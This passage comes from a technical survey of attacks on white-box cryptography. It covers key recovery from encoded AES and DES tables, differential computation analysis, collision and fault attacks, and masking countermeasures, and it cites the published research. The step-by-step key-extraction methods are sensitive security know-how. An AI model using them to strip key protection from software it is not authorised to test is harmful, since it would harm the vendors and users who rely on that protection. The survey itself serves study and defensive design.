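If the vendor shuffled the bytes, she has the 16 bytes of a round key in an unknown order. There are 4! orders within each of the four groups and 4! orders of the groups, which makes (4!)⁵, or about 8 million, possible orders. To choose among them, she extracts the next round key and checks whether the AES key expansion turns the first round key into the second. In practice only the right order passes, and she can then compute the original key.

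Each round has 16 encodings, and recovering each one takes 2²⁴ steps, so a round takes 16 × 2²⁴ = 2²⁸ steps. Billet and colleagues allowed for three consecutive rounds, for a total of 3 × 2²⁸, or about 805 million steps. An ordinary PC can do this in a few minutes. The attacker solves for the encodings one at a time, so the 2⁷⁶⁹ possible constructions of a key table do not slow the attack.

### From 2³⁰ steps to 2²²

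In 2012 Tolhuizen found a way to recover an encoding up to its affine part in about 35 × 2⁸ (8,960) steps instead of 2²⁴. In *Two Attacks on a White-Box AES Implementation* (2014), Lepoint, Rivain and colleagues calculated that this alone would only halve the work of the whole attack, to 2²⁹, because the search for δ and c now took most of the time, so they sped up that search too.

Billet and colleagues had used all 256 entries of a candidate map to test whether it was affine. Lepoint and colleagues begin with a single equation that every affine map f satisfies:

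f(e₁ ⊕ e₂) = f(0) ⊕ f(e₁) ⊕ f(e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are bytes with a single bit set. The check takes four lookups, and a random rearrangement of the bytes passes it only once in 253 tries, so a wrong guess takes fewer than five lookups on average. Two rounds have 32 encodings, and each needs about 2¹⁵ guesses, so the total is 32 × 2¹⁵ × 5, or about 5.2 million lookups. Lepoint and colleagues round this to 2²². They also gave an explicit method for putting shuffled key bytes in order, with a work factor below 2¹³.

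Removing the nonlinear part of the encodings now takes fewer than 2¹⁹ steps, which adds almost nothing to the attacker's total work.

Lepoint and colleagues also found an independent attack that costs about the same. It works on the basic design, without shuffled bytes. The attacker looks for bytes a and b such that the round-1 inputs (a, 00, 00, 00) and (00, b, 00, 00) give the same first output byte. Q₀ is one-to-one, so the values under the encoding agree too. If uₐ is the S-box output that belongs to a in the first position, and v_b is the one that belongs to b in the second position, each collision gives her a linear equation:

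02·(u₀ ⊕ uₐ) = 03·(v₀ ⊕ v_b)

Each of the four output bytes gives 255 useful collisions, which makes 1,020 equations in 510 unknown differences. In every experiment, the equations determined all these differences up to one common factor. That leaves 2¹⁶ candidates for the S-box outputs in the first position.

To test a candidate, the attacker applies the inverse S-box while varying one nibble of the encoded input over its 16 values and holding the other fixed. Because each encoding is only 4 bits wide, it just reorders those 16 values, so with the right candidate the 16 results XOR to zero. A wrong candidate passes about once in 256 tries. The test needs 2¹⁶ × 16 = 2²⁰ operations for each group of four bytes, or 2²² for the whole round.

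The collision attack also affects code lifting. In *Another Nail in the Coffin of White-Box AES Implementations*, Lepoint and Rivain (2013) used it to recover the external encodings along with the key. An attacker who has both can replace the whole protected component with a short ordinary program that accepts and returns data in the same encoded form.

### Why the layers come apart

Part of the 2004 attack depends on details of AES, such as the coefficients of MixColumns, but the basic weakness is more general. The input decoding P, the key addition and the S-box all act on one byte at a time, so together they form one secret rearrangement of byte values. An encoded round is therefore a layer of secret byte maps, a public linear map and another layer of secret byte maps. Cryptographers call this structure SAS, where S is a layer of small nonlinear maps, called S-boxes, and A is an affine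 map on the whole block.

Biryukov and Shamir broke a stronger structure before the first white-box design appeared. Their 2001 paper, *Structural Cryptanalysis of SASAS*, attacked a cipher whose five layers were all secret. The cipher had 128-bit blocks, 8-bit S-boxes and about 113,000 secret bits. The attack used 2¹⁶ chosen plaintexts and about 2²⁸ steps, and took a few seconds on a PC.

The attack begins with 256 plaintexts in which one byte takes every value and the others stay constant. The first layer of S-boxes only reorders the values of that byte. After the first affine layer, each byte of the block either takes all 256 values once or takes each value an even number of times. The second layer of S-boxes preserves this property. In both cases, the 256 values of each byte XOR to zero, and the second affine layer keeps that sum at zero, so the inputs to each S-box in the last layer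 also XOR to zero.

The attacker sees the outputs of these S-boxes. She treats the 256 entries of each inverse S-box as unknowns, so each set of plaintexts gives her a linear equation for every S-box. With enough sets, she can solve for the entire last layer, but only up to an affine map on each S-box, because the equations never determine more than 247 of the 256 unknowns. She can absorb the difference into the next layer. She then removes the S-boxes and attacks the layers underneath. The result is an equivalent description of the cipher that encrypts and decrypts correctly, though its parts may differ from the original's.

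Adding rounds does not help a white-box designer much, because the attacker can stop the program between any two rounds and attack each one separately. Wider encodings help more, but they require larger tables. For k S-boxes of m bits each, Biryukov and Shamir's attack takes about k × 2³ᵐ steps, while a table for one S-box has 2ᵐ entries, so doubling the size of the tables increases the attacker's work only eightfold. With 16-bit S-boxes and 1,024-bit blocks, the attack would take about 2⁵⁴ steps, and each S-box would need 65,536 entries, compared with 256 for an 8-bit S-box. The attack fails if the S-boxes in the last layer are not one-to-one, but ordinary encodings must be one-to-one so that the next table can undo them.

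Billet and colleagues had suggested designing a new cipher for the white-box setting. Biryukov, Bouillaguet and Khovratovich did so in 2014, using a layered structure called ASASA. In their white-box version, the user receives a small cipher, on 16-bit blocks for example, as a single table of all its outputs. The intermediate layers never appear in the program, so the user cannot read the values between them. Only the owner has the short, layered description, which the user should not be able to work out from the table.

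*Key-Recovery Attacks on ASASA* (Minaud, Derbez and colleagues, 2015) broke the smallest white-box versions of ASASA, for which the designers had claimed 64-bit security, in under a minute on a laptop. Dinur, Dunkelman, Kranz and Leander independently found a similar attack. Minaud and colleagues also attacked a black-box version with 128-bit blocks. An invertible 8-bit S-box has algebraic degree at most 7, meaning that each output bit is a polynomial in the input bits with at most seven of them in any term. Two layers of S-boxes therefore have degree at most 49, so the outputs XOR to zero over any affine set of 2⁵⁰ inputs. The attack exploits this low degree and the fact that each S-box mixes only eight bits. It takes about 2⁶³ steps and as many chosen plaintexts, which is a lot of work but far less than the 2¹²⁸ the designers had claimed.

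*Decomposition attack on SASASASAS* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2015) extended the attacks to ciphers with up to nine secret layers. The extended attacks work only if the square of the S-box width is smaller than the block width, as it is for 8-bit S-boxes in a 128-bit block (64 < 128).

### Later designs and their breaks

DES with external encodings remained unbroken three years longer than the AES design. In 2007, Wyseur, Michiels, Gorissen and Preneel extracted its key with a differential attack, which changes encoded values inside a round and tracks how the changes spread. The attack takes about 2¹⁴ steps on average and works for any external encodings because it starts from the inner rounds. *Cryptanalysis of White Box DES Implementations*, presented at the same conference by Goubin, Masereel and Quisquater, gives a general method for attacking DES with or without external encodings.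 Both attacks also defeated a variant by Link and Neumann, who had altered the DES design to resist earlier attacks.

Designers of new AES programs tried to avoid giving attackers a clean SAS structure. In 2006, Bringer, Chabanne and Dottax proposed adding random equations to the rounds, along with disturbances that cancel before the final output, and covering the whole system with large linear encodings. A later version also replaced the public AES S-boxes with secret ones. In 2010, De Mulder, Wyseur and Preneel showed how to identify and remove the added equations. They then eliminated the linear encodings and recovered an equivalent key in at most 2¹⁷ steps.

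Xiao and Lai (2009) used encodings that each cover at least two bytes, so the attacker could no longer isolate a single encoded byte as Billet and colleagues had. They made these encodings linear to keep the program to a manageable size. De Mulder, Roelse and Preneel broke the design in 2012 in about 2³² steps, using a known algorithm for the linear equivalence problem. The problem is to find linear maps A and B such that G = B ∘ F ∘ A, given two nonlinear functions F and G. The algorithm guesses the values of A at a few points and uses F and G to turn these into values of B. Because B is linear, a few values determine many more, which F and G turn back into new values of A. A wrong guess soon leads to a contradiction. In this attack, one function is known from AES and the attacker can compute the other from the tables, so the unknown maps are the encodings.

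In 2010 Karroumi proposed hiding which version of AES the program computes. Writing the bytes of AES in a different representation of the field and changing its constants to match gives a dual cipher, which computes the same function as AES on translated bytes. The field has 30 representations, 255 multipliers and 8 symmetries, which give 61,200 possible translations. Karroumi chose one at random for each group of four bytes in each round, kept the choices secret and applied the encodings from 2002 on top. He argued that this raised the work factor of the 2004 attack to 2⁹³, because the attacker would not know which dual cipher was in use.

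Lepoint and colleagues proved that the attacker doesn't need to know which dual cipher Karroumi chose. Let Δ be the secret translation for one group of four bytes. The dual round translates its input with Δ, computes the ordinary AES round in the new representation and leaves the result translated. If the program then applies a secret encoding B, the attacker sees B ∘ Δ applied to the ordinary AES output. But B ∘ Δ is also a secret rearrangement of the 256 byte values, and the 2004 attack works for any such rearrangement. The same is true at the input. A dual round with one set of encodings is therefore an ordinary AES round with another set and the same key bytes, so the attacker can run the 2004 attack unchanged.

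Ranea, Vandersmissen and Preneel moved away from small S-boxes altogether in 2022. They turned to ARX ciphers, which use only addition, rotation and exclusive-or on whole words, and took the cipher Speck as their example. A table for the sum of two 32-bit words would need 2⁶⁴ entries, so they stored equations instead. If z is the sum of x and y modulo a power of two, neighbouring bits satisfy

xᵢ₊₁ ⊕ yᵢ₊₁ ⊕ zᵢ₊₁ = xᵢyᵢ ⊕ (xᵢ ⊕ yᵢ)(xᵢ ⊕ yᵢ ⊕ zᵢ)

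The right-hand side is the carry into bit i + 1. Each term multiplies at most two bits, whereas a formula for z using only x and y has terms that grow longer with each bit position. Once the program fills in x and y, the equations are linear in z and easy to solve. The designers could therefore encode the whole block at once, even with some quadratic maps, and still store the resulting equations. They call this an implicit implementation because the program stores a relation between input and output rather than a rule for computing the output from the input.

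Biryukov, Lambin and Udovenko broke it in 2023. They ignored the stored equations and treated each encoded round as a black box. From its inputs and outputs, they separated the round into its parts and recovered the key, even with external encodings at both ends. They tested the attacks on versions of Speck with 32-bit and 64-bit blocks and concluded that a single ARX round is too weak to serve as the unit of a white-box program. The round's only nonlinear step is one addition, and encoding the whole block did not compensate for that simplicity.

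| Year | Design | New idea | First published break | Delay | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Chow and colleagues, DES without external encodings | Encoded tables with widened S-boxes | The designers; Jacob and others, 2002 | Under 1 year | About 2¹³ encryptions (designers' attack) |
| 2002 | Chow and colleagues, AES | Mixing bijections and external encodings | Billet and colleagues, 2004 | 2 years | Under 2³⁰, later 2²² |
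| 2002 | Chow and colleagues, DES with external encodings | Encoded input and output | Wyseur and others; Goubin and colleagues, 2007 | 5 years | About 2¹⁴ (Wyseur and others) |
| 2004 | Link and Neumann, DES | Changes to resist earlier attacks | Wyseur and others; Goubin and colleagues, 2007 | 3 years | About 2¹⁴ (Wyseur and others) |
| 2006 | Bringer and others, AES variant | Random equations and disturbances | De Mulder and others, 2010 | 4 years | 2¹⁷ |
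| 2009 | Xiao and Lai, AES | Linear encodings over two or more bytes | De Mulder and others, 2012 | 3 years | About 2³² |
| 2010 | Karroumi, AES | Secret dual ciphers | Lepoint and colleagues, 2013 | 3 years | 2²² |
| 2014 | Biryukov and others, ASASA | New cipher delivered as complete small tables | Minaud and colleagues; Dinur and others, 2015 | 1 year | Under a minute for the smallest versions |
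| 2022 | Ranea and others, Speck | Stored equations and encodings over the whole block | Biryukov and others, 2023 | 1 year | Practical on test versions |

The delays are weak evidence of how hard the designs were to break, because few people worked on these problems and a design could remain unbroken for years because nobody had tried. The work factors are better evidence. Where the table gives a number of steps, it never exceeds about 2³², which a PC can manage, while recovering an AES-128 key is supposed to take up to 2¹²⁸ steps.

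### What the breaks do not prove

Defenders reply that all these attacks exploit particular designs. Billet and colleagues agreed, noting that parts of their attack depend on AES. They drew no general conclusion about other white-box programs and said only that building a strong one is evidently not easy. Muir argues that the breaks of white-box AES and DES do not reveal a flaw that every such program must share, and that new techniques might still produce a strong one. He worked at Irdeto, which sells content protection, so he had a professional interest in the question. Roelse had the same interest, yet he helped to break Xiao and Lai's design and to speed up the 2004 attack.

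A finite list of broken designs cannot show that the next one will fail, but the attacks cover more than the particular programs in the table. The published attacks had relied on properties of AES and DES, so Michiels, Gorissen and Hollmann (2008), in *Cryptanalysis of White-Box Implementations*, asked whether the 2002 techniques might work for another cipher. They identified a class of ciphers for which those techniques fail. Biryukov and Shamir assumed nothing about the contents of the S-boxes or the affine maps. A designer who again puts small secret encodings around a thin round should therefore expect a similar attack to work, whatever the cipher. The evidence is weaker against designs that take another approach, of which the implicit implementation of Speck is only one.

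Vendors have a more practical defence. Academic attacks of this kind require knowledge of the design, and the attacker must first reverse all the layers of code obfuscation around it, as Teuwen (2016) pointed out in a conference talk. Companies therefore kept their designs secret and added integrity checks and anti-debugging tricks. To compute f₀₁ ∘ f₀₀⁻¹, an attacker must first find out which of thousands of disguised instructions make up a round. This protects the key only from attackers who need to know where the rounds are.

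## Attacks that need no knowledge of the design

Differential computation analysis (DCA) can extract a key from a white-box program without any knowledge of how the program works inside. Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2016), in *Design de cryptographie white-box*, presented it as a way to assess products without knowing their tables or reverse-engineering them. Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Cryptography*, gave a fuller account and added fault analysis, which relies on deliberate errors. Both methods come from attacks that researchers developed against hardware in the 1990s. In differential power analysis, an attacker measures how much power a chip draws during many encryptions and looks for a statistical link to values predicted from guesses of the key. DCA does the same with a log of the program's memory accesses.

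### How DCA works

The attacker must be able to run the program a few dozen to a few thousand times and know either the plaintexts or the ciphertexts. She runs it under an instrumentation tool such as Valgrind or Pin, which inserts code into a running program and can log every memory access. She first records one complete run and plots the memory addresses against time. Ten similar blocks in the plot suggest AES-128 and 16 suggest DES, so she learns which cipher to attack and roughly where its first round is. She can skip this step if she has the disk space to record every run in full.

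Next the attacker runs the program on random plaintexts and logs one type of data, such as every byte the program writes to its stack (a region of working memory) or the lowest byte of every address it reads. The addresses are useful because the address of a table lookup depends on the encoded value. She splits each logged byte into its eight bits, which gives her a computation trace for each run, a long row of 0s and 1s in which each position corresponds to the same step of the program in every run. The trace records each bit separately, unlike a power measurement, which mixes many bits together.

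To find the first byte of an AES-128 key, she proceeds as follows:

1. Guess a value k for the key byte.
2. For each trace, calculate one bit of S(p ⊕ k), where p is the first byte of that run's plaintext and S is the public S-box.
3. Sort the traces into two groups according to whether this bit is 0 or 1.
4. At each position in the traces, calculate the fraction of 1s in each group and subtract one from the other. The largest difference at any position, ignoring its sign, is the score.
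5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other seven bits of S(p ⊕ k) and keep the highest of the eight scores.
6. Repeat all this for the other 255 values of k and choose the value with the highest score.

If the guess is right, the program computed the predicted bit in some form, and the two groups should differ at the point where it did so. A wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random, so the groups look much alike. Alpirez Bock and colleagues illustrate this with 100 traces of a program that has no encodings. The right guess scored 1 because the plain bit appeared in the traces, while the wrong guess they plotted stayed below 0.3.

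The attacker can use the same traces for all 16 key bytes, so she tests 4,096 guesses in total instead of 2¹²⁸. She sorts the traces once for each of the eight bits predicted per guess, or 32,768 times in all, which is still little work for a laptop.

### Why random encodings leave a correlation

Encodings do not prevent this in a program without external encodings, even though the program never handles S(p ⊕ k) in plain form. Such a program takes plain bytes in round 1, so its first key tables have only output encodings. Each of those covers just 4 bits, which is too narrow to hide the key byte on its own.

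Let s be one nibble of the S-box output. The attacker predicts one bit of s, and the trace contains one bit of its encoded form. Each of these bits equals 1 for exactly eight of the 16 possible values of s. Suppose that both equal 1 for c of the values. In the group of traces with a predicted 1, the encoded bit is then 1 in a fraction c/8 of cases. In the other group the fraction is (8 − c)/8. The difference is

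c/8 − (8 − c)/8 = (c − 4)/4

which is also the correlation between the two bits. If c is 6, for example, the encoded bit is 1 in 75% of one group and 25% of the other, and the correlation is 0.5.

The encoding hides the predicted bit only if c is exactly 4. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight values of s give an encoded 1. In 70 × 70 = 4,900 of them, four of the eight values lie on each side, so the correlation is zero for only about 38% of random encodings:

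| Values of s for which both bits are 1 | Correlation | Share of random encodings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 38.1% |
| 3 or 5 | ±0.25 | 48.7% |
| 2 or 6 | ±0.5 | 12.2% |
| 1 or 7 | ±0.75 | 1.0% |
| 0 or 8 | ±1 | 0.02% |

The attacker also has 32 chances to find a correlation, because she can predict any of the eight bits of the S-box output and compare it with any of the four encoded bits in its nibble. Alpirez Bock and colleagues generated 10,000 S-box tables with random keys and random 4-bit encodings. The best correlation for the right key was 0.5 in 7,107 of them and 0.75 in 2,804. DCA failed on three tables. In one of these, the right key reached only 0.25 and a wrong one reached 0.28.

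Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues were the first to explain formally why the right guess scores so well, in *On the Ineffectiveness of Internal Encodings* (2018). The attack also requires wrong guesses to score badly, and Rivain and Wang explained why they do in *Analysis and Improvement of Differential Computation Attacks against Internally-Encoded White-Box Implementations* (2019). Each value of s is produced by 16 different plaintext bytes. The right guess puts all 16 in the same group, while a wrong guess scatters them across both groups, making the predicted bit behave like an unrelated function of the plaintext byte. Its chance agreements with the encoded bit then average out over 256 inputs instead of 16. In Rivain and Wang's model, the standard deviation of the correlation is 1/√255 (about 0.06) for a wrong guess and 1/√15 (about 0.26) for the right one. A non-zero correlation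 for the right guess is at least 0.25, four times the typical size for a wrong guess, so the right guess usually scores higher than all 255 wrong ones.

Mixing bijections complicate the attack because each bit that enters a 4-bit encoding is then the exclusive-or of several S-box bits, and the other bits hide the one the attacker predicts. Alpirez Bock and colleagues proved that for a linear map on its own, the right guess scores 1 if some row of the matrix copies a single S-box bit, and 0 otherwise. When 4-bit encodings follow the linear map, a predicted bit can still leak if fixing it restricts a mixed nibble to eight of its 16 values. This happened in OpenWhiteBox, an open-source version of the 2002 AES design, where the right key byte produced seven peaks of almost 0.5 with 2,000 traces.

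An attacker can avoid relying on such luck by predicting every exclusive-or of the eight S-box bits. There are 255, and one of them must equal a bit that enters the encoding. The 4-bit argument then applies again. A key table has 32 output bits, each with its own combination, so she will probably hit one of them early. Alpirez Bock and colleagues calculate that 34 combinations are enough to find a key byte with 99% probability, which makes the attack only about four times slower. Researchers still disagree about which linear maps leak. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the Computation Analysis against Internal Encodings in White-Box Implementations* that Lee and others, in later work, attribute the leak to imbalance in the encodings and deny that the number of 1s in a matrix row matters.

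### Results on public programs

Bos and colleagues tried DCA on programs that other people had published, mostly as puzzles for security conferences. The table gives their results as Alpirez Bock and colleagues report them:

| Program | Cipher | Protection | Traces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyseur's challenge, 2007 | DES | Encoded tables based on the 2002 design and Link and Neumann's variant, with Wyseur's own changes | 65 | Whole key |
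| Hack.lu challenge, 2009 | AES-128 | Tables without encodings | 16 | Whole key |
| SSTIC challenge, 2012 | DES | Tables without encodings | 16 | Whole key |
| Klinec's program, 2013, basic attack | AES-128 | Karroumi's dual ciphers and encodings | 2,000 | 15 of 16 key bytes |
| Klinec's program, 2013, different predicted value | AES-128 | Same | About 500 | Whole key |
| NoSuchCon challenge, 2013 | AES | Unknown external encodings at both ends | – | Attack not possible |

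The 16-trace results are weak evidence about serious protection, because those two programs had no encodings. The designer of the Hack.lu puzzle wanted contestants to solve it within days. Wyseur's program is a better test because it withstood five years of public scrutiny before Muir and a hacker called SysK independently solved it in 2012. SysK used a form of differential cryptanalysis that required detailed knowledge of the tables. With DCA, the whole attack took less than an hour, including the download.

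Klinec wrote his program for a master's thesis, following Karroumi's design. The basic attack found 15 of the 16 key bytes but gave no strong candidate for the last, which an attacker could find by trying all 256 values. Bos and colleagues then tried predicting the bits of an intermediate value in the AES S-box, which inverts its input in the AES field and then applies an affine map to the inverse. Each output bit is therefore an exclusive-or of several bits of the inverse, possibly flipped, so predicting the inverse's bits gave them eight new combinations to test. These revealed all 16 bytes. The combinations that leak vary from one generated program to the next, but the two attacks together always found the whole key. Recording 500 traces took about 200 seconds on a laptop, and the analysis took less than 30 seconds.

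When a predicted bit did not reveal the key byte in Klinec's implementation, the right value often ranked last of the 256 candidates. This happens because the 4-bit encodings make the correlation for the right guess a multiple of 0.25, so it is either large or exactly zero, while the wrong guesses all show small random correlations. An attacker can therefore treat a correlation unusually close to zero as a sign of the right key byte.

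Sanfelix, Mune and de Haas, in *Unboxing the White-Box*, repeated the tests at the security company Riscure. They needed 60 traces for Wyseur's program, 16 for each of the programs without encodings, and 2,000 plus some manual work for Klinec's. They chose the same programs as a 2015 preprint by Bos and colleagues for comparison, so their results confirm the attack on those programs but add no new programs to the sample. They also say that a number of commercial products they assessed were vulnerable, but they do not name or count them.

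### Wider encodings

The obvious remedy is to encode whole bytes. To limit the extra memory, Alpirez Bock and colleagues suggested using 8-bit encodings only for the key tables of the first and last rounds, which DCA normally targets. If a table stores S(p ⊕ k) under an arbitrary 8-bit encoding, any other key byte could produce the same table under a different encoding, so the table hides k even though its input p is unencoded. Wang simulated attacks that predict a single bit of the S-box output. They succeeded for 97% of random 4-bit encodings, 80% of 5-bit ones, 37% of 6-bit ones and 7% of 7-bit ones. With 8-bit encodings the rate was 0.2%, no better than a blind guess.

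Rivain and Wang showed that the attacker can get round this by predicting a later value. The target only has to depend on more plaintext bits than the encoding covers, and in a good cipher every value soon does. In AES, a suitable target is a byte that leaves MixColumns in the first round. If the attacker varies two plaintext bytes and holds the other two in the group fixed, this byte equals

02·S(p₀ ⊕ k₀) ⊕ 03·S(p₁ ⊕ k₁) ⊕ constant

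There are 65,536 pairs of plaintext bytes but only 256 possible results, so 256 pairs share each encoded value. The key determines which pairs share a value, regardless of the encoding. The constant does not matter either, since it flips a predicted bit in every trace or in none. The attacker must now guess key bytes in pairs, which takes 65,536 guesses for each pair, or 524,288 for the whole key.

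With 8-bit encodings, a non-zero correlation may be as small as 1/64, compared with 1/4 for 4-bit encodings, so the attacker needs more traces to distinguish it from chance. Rivain and Wang broke a public AES program with 8-bit encodings using about 1,800 traces, after DCA had failed to break it.

Their collision attack does much better because it compares runs. Encodings are one-to-one, so two runs have the same encoded value at some point exactly when they have the same plain value there. For every pair of runs, the attacker notes at each position whether the recorded values agree. For each key guess, she calculates whether the plain values should agree. If the guess is right, her calculations match the recorded results for every pair at the target's position, whatever the encoding, while a wrong guess almost certainly gives a mismatch for at least one pair.

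The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of runs. Sixty runs form 1,770 pairs, and with 256 possible values, about seven should agree by chance, so about 60 traces were enough to break the same program. Under Rivain and Wang's idealised model, 85 traces give at least a 94% chance of success if the attacker knows which position to examine. An attacker who has to search a million positions needs only 120 traces for about the same chance.

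They also adapted mutual information analysis, which measures how much one value reduces the uncertainty about another. A secret encoding only relabels the values, which does not change this measure. With the right key guess, the recorded value completely determines the predicted one. The attack broke the same program with about 70 traces.

Even wider encodings would not help much. The number of traces these two attacks need grows roughly as the square root of the number of values an encoding can take, while the size of an XOR table grows as the square of that number. With 16-bit encodings, one XOR table would take more than 8 GB, and Wang estimates that either attack would still succeed with a few hundred traces. Both attacks depend on the encoding being one-to-one, so a countermeasure that encodes the same plain value differently from run to run, as masking does, could stop them in cases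 where DCA still works.

Tang and colleagues mention two related attacks. One, by Banik and others, uses specially chosen pairs of plaintexts to detect equal intermediate values. The other, by Zeyad and others, sorts traces into buckets by a value that depends on the key.

### Fault analysis of AES

An attacker who can change the program's data does not need statistics. She encrypts a plaintext normally, then encrypts it again and introduces an error by changing a byte near the end of the calculation. The difference between the two ciphertexts reveals part of the last round key. Alpirez Bock and colleagues and Sanfelix and colleagues attacked AES with a version that Dusart, Letourneux and Vivolo had devised for hardware. Later versions need fewer errors, which matters with a smartcard that may destroy itself when it detects an attack. In software, the attacker can introduce more errors with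 little effort or risk, so she can use the simpler method.

Suppose she alters one byte of the state just before MixColumns in round 9, the last round with this step. Let δ be the exclusive-or of the old and new values. MixColumns spreads the change over a group of four bytes. If she altered the first byte of the group, the four bytes change by 02·δ, δ, δ and 03·δ. After that, the cipher only applies S-boxes, moves bytes and adds round keys, so the other 12 bytes stay correct. If the change was in the first group, the wrong ciphertext bytes are numbers 0, 7, 10 and 13, counting from 0.

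Let O₀ be the correct first byte of the ciphertext, O₀′ the faulty one and κ₀ the matching byte of the last round key. The attacker can guess κ₀ and undo the last S-box in both cases:

S⁻¹(O₀ ⊕ κ₀) ⊕ S⁻¹(O₀′ ⊕ κ₀) = 02·δ

The attacker knows neither κ₀ nor δ. But the other three wrong bytes give similar equations with the same δ, and only a few sets of key bytes satisfy all four equations.

For example, suppose the first byte of the ciphertext changes from 48 to 57 (in hexadecimal). If κ₀ is 2B, the inputs to the S-box were 00 and 01, which differ by 01, so δ is 8D and the other three S-box inputs must have changed by 8D, 8D and 8C. If κ₀ is 00, the inputs were D4 and DA, which differ by 0E, so δ is 07 and the other three must have changed by 07, 07 and 09. The attacker checks the other wrong bytes to see which key bytes would give these changes.

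Four key bytes have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. The four changes that a guess implies could form any of 255⁴ combinations, but only 255 of these have the right pattern, so about one guess in 16.6 million passes and about 259 candidates remain on average. If the attacker doesn't know which of the four bytes in the group she altered, about four times as many remain. She can find the candidates without trying every guess, because for each of the 255 values of δ she can solve for the four key bytes separately. A second error in the same group nearly always leaves only the right candidate. Two well-placed errors in each of the four groups, eight in all, should therefore reveal the last round key, and the attacker can run the AES-128 key expansion backwards from there. For longer AES keys she needs a second round key, so she undoes the last round and repeats the attack one round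 earlier. A similar method finds DES round keys six bits at a time.

Encodings inside the program make no difference, because the attacker can alter an encoded byte without knowing what it stands for. As long as exactly one byte of the underlying state changes, the equations hold for some δ. She doesn't have to understand the code to find the right place either, since she can alter values at random and look at the ciphertexts. An error before MixColumns in round 8 spreads beyond four bytes, while one after the last MixColumns affects a single byte. She keeps a result if exactly four bytes are wrong, in one of the expected patterns.

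Sanfelix and colleagues extracted the key from Wyseur's program with 40 errors, the SSTIC program with 60, Klinec's with 80 and the Hack.lu program with 90. Many randomly placed errors are useless or fall in a group the attacker has already solved, which may be why both AES programs took far more than eight. Alpirez Bock and colleagues report the same four numbers, but their co-authors included Sanfelix and Mune, so the report is not independent confirmation. DCA needed fewer runs than fault analysis on the programs without encodings, but more on Klinec's. Sanfelix and colleagues do not think the number of runs matters much, because either attack takes minutes once the attacker has instrumented the program.

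Smartcards often defend against errors by running a calculation twice and withholding the output if the results differ. In the white-box setting, the attacker can see the comparison and copy the faulty result over the correct one. Sanfelix and colleagues suggest carrying redundant data through the encoded calculation, or choosing encodings that spread an error over more of the state so that the usual equations no longer apply. They had not tested either idea thoroughly.

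### What external encodings prevent

External encodings interfere with both attacks. If an unknown map F encodes the input, the attacker doesn't know the byte p that enters the first S-box and cannot predict S(p ⊕ k). If an unknown map G encodes the output, she cannot undo the last S-box to compare a correct result with a faulty one. This is why neither attack worked on the NoSuchCon program, which used external encodings. But the DCA researchers eventually recovered both the key and the encodings with an algebraic attack, after what they describe as a painful effort to remove the code obfuscation.

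DCA needs plain data at only one end of the cipher. If the input has an external encoding and the output does not, the attacker can work backwards from the ciphertext and predict values in the last round. It also matters where the encoding takes place. The video player removes G on the customer's laptop, where she can read the decrypted film and use it for either attack. DCA broke Klinec's program with external encodings as easily as the version without them, because the attackers knew the plaintexts before the encoding.

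Fault analysis may work even when the output encoding stays secret. Sanfelix and colleagues considered the attack infeasible in that case, but *A DFA attack on White-box implementations of AES* (Amadori, Michiels and Roelse, 2019) presents a version for programs with simple output encodings.

A payment application usually cannot use external encodings, because the bank's system has to check its codes with the standard cipher. Its designer has to protect the values inside the program instead, and most attempts have used masking, a technique borrowed from smartcards.

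## Masking countermeasures and the public contests

Masking splits each sensitive bit x into n bits, called shares, whose exclusive-or is x:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

The program picks all but one of the shares at random and sets the last so that the exclusive-or of all the shares equals x. Cryptographers call this linear masking because exclusive-or alone is enough to recover x. Anyone who sees only some of the shares learns nothing about x. Basic DCA compares its prediction with one recorded bit at a time, so it finds no correlation.

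The program must run the whole cipher without recombining the shares. For exclusive-or, it can combine the shares of two values pair by pair. Logical AND is harder because it multiplies two bits. If x and y are each split into two shares, xy expands into the products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. Adding x₁y₁ and x₁y₂ directly would give x₁y, which reveals y whenever x₁ is 1, so the program must mix in fresh random bits that cancel later. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner published the standard method in 2003.

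### Random numbers on the attacker's machine

A smartcard can take its random bits from a generator on the chip. A program on a laptop would have to get them from the operating system, and an attacker who controls the laptop can make it return zeros every time. All the random shares are then 0, and the last share is x itself. White-box programs therefore have to derive their random bits from the input, the only thing that changes from run to run, so the same plaintext always produces the same shares.

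Wang says that the output of such a generator must look random and that its code must be hard to tell apart from the surrounding cipher. Its design must also stay secret, because an attacker who knows it can calculate every share from the plaintext. Giving a well-known generator its own secret key doesn't solve this, since the attacker could target that key with DCA. Keeping the design secret conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. Wang accepts the conflict because he thinks it is almost impossible to provide any security against an attacker who knows the full design.

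An attacker who is willing to change values can also search for the random-bit generator directly. Flipping a bit of the real cipher state changes the ciphertext, but flipping a random bit before the program uses it to make shares does not, because the effects cancel.

### Linear decoding analysis

Higher-order DCA is the obvious attack on linear masking. The attacker guesses which recorded bits are the shares, combines them and correlates the result with her prediction. She limits the search to a window, a stretch of the program that probably contains all the shares. Even so, a window of 1,000 recorded bits contains about 8 × 10¹² sets of five bits, and a sixth share multiplies that number by about 166. The number of operations in the program grows only with the square of the number of shares, so adding shares seems to favor the designer.

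But the attacker can use linear algebra to calculate where the shares are instead of guessing. Biryukov and Udovenko described this attack in *Attacks and Countermeasures for White-box Designs* (2018), and Goubin, Paillier, Rivain and Wang found it independently. Wang calls it linear decoding analysis (LDA).

Suppose a window has four recorded bits, v₁ to v₄, and the attacker suspects that some of them are the shares of an S-box output bit s. She introduces an unknown zᵢ for each recorded bit, which is 1 if vᵢ is a share and 0 if it is not. Each run of the program then gives her one linear equation:

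| Run | v₁ v₂ v₃ v₄ | s, right key guess | Equation | s, wrong key guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 | z₁ ⊕ z₄ = 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 | z₂ ⊕ z₃ = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 | z₁ ⊕ z₂ = 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 | z₃ ⊕ z₄ = 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 1 1 0 | 0 | z₁ ⊕ z₂ ⊕ z₃ = 0 | 1 |
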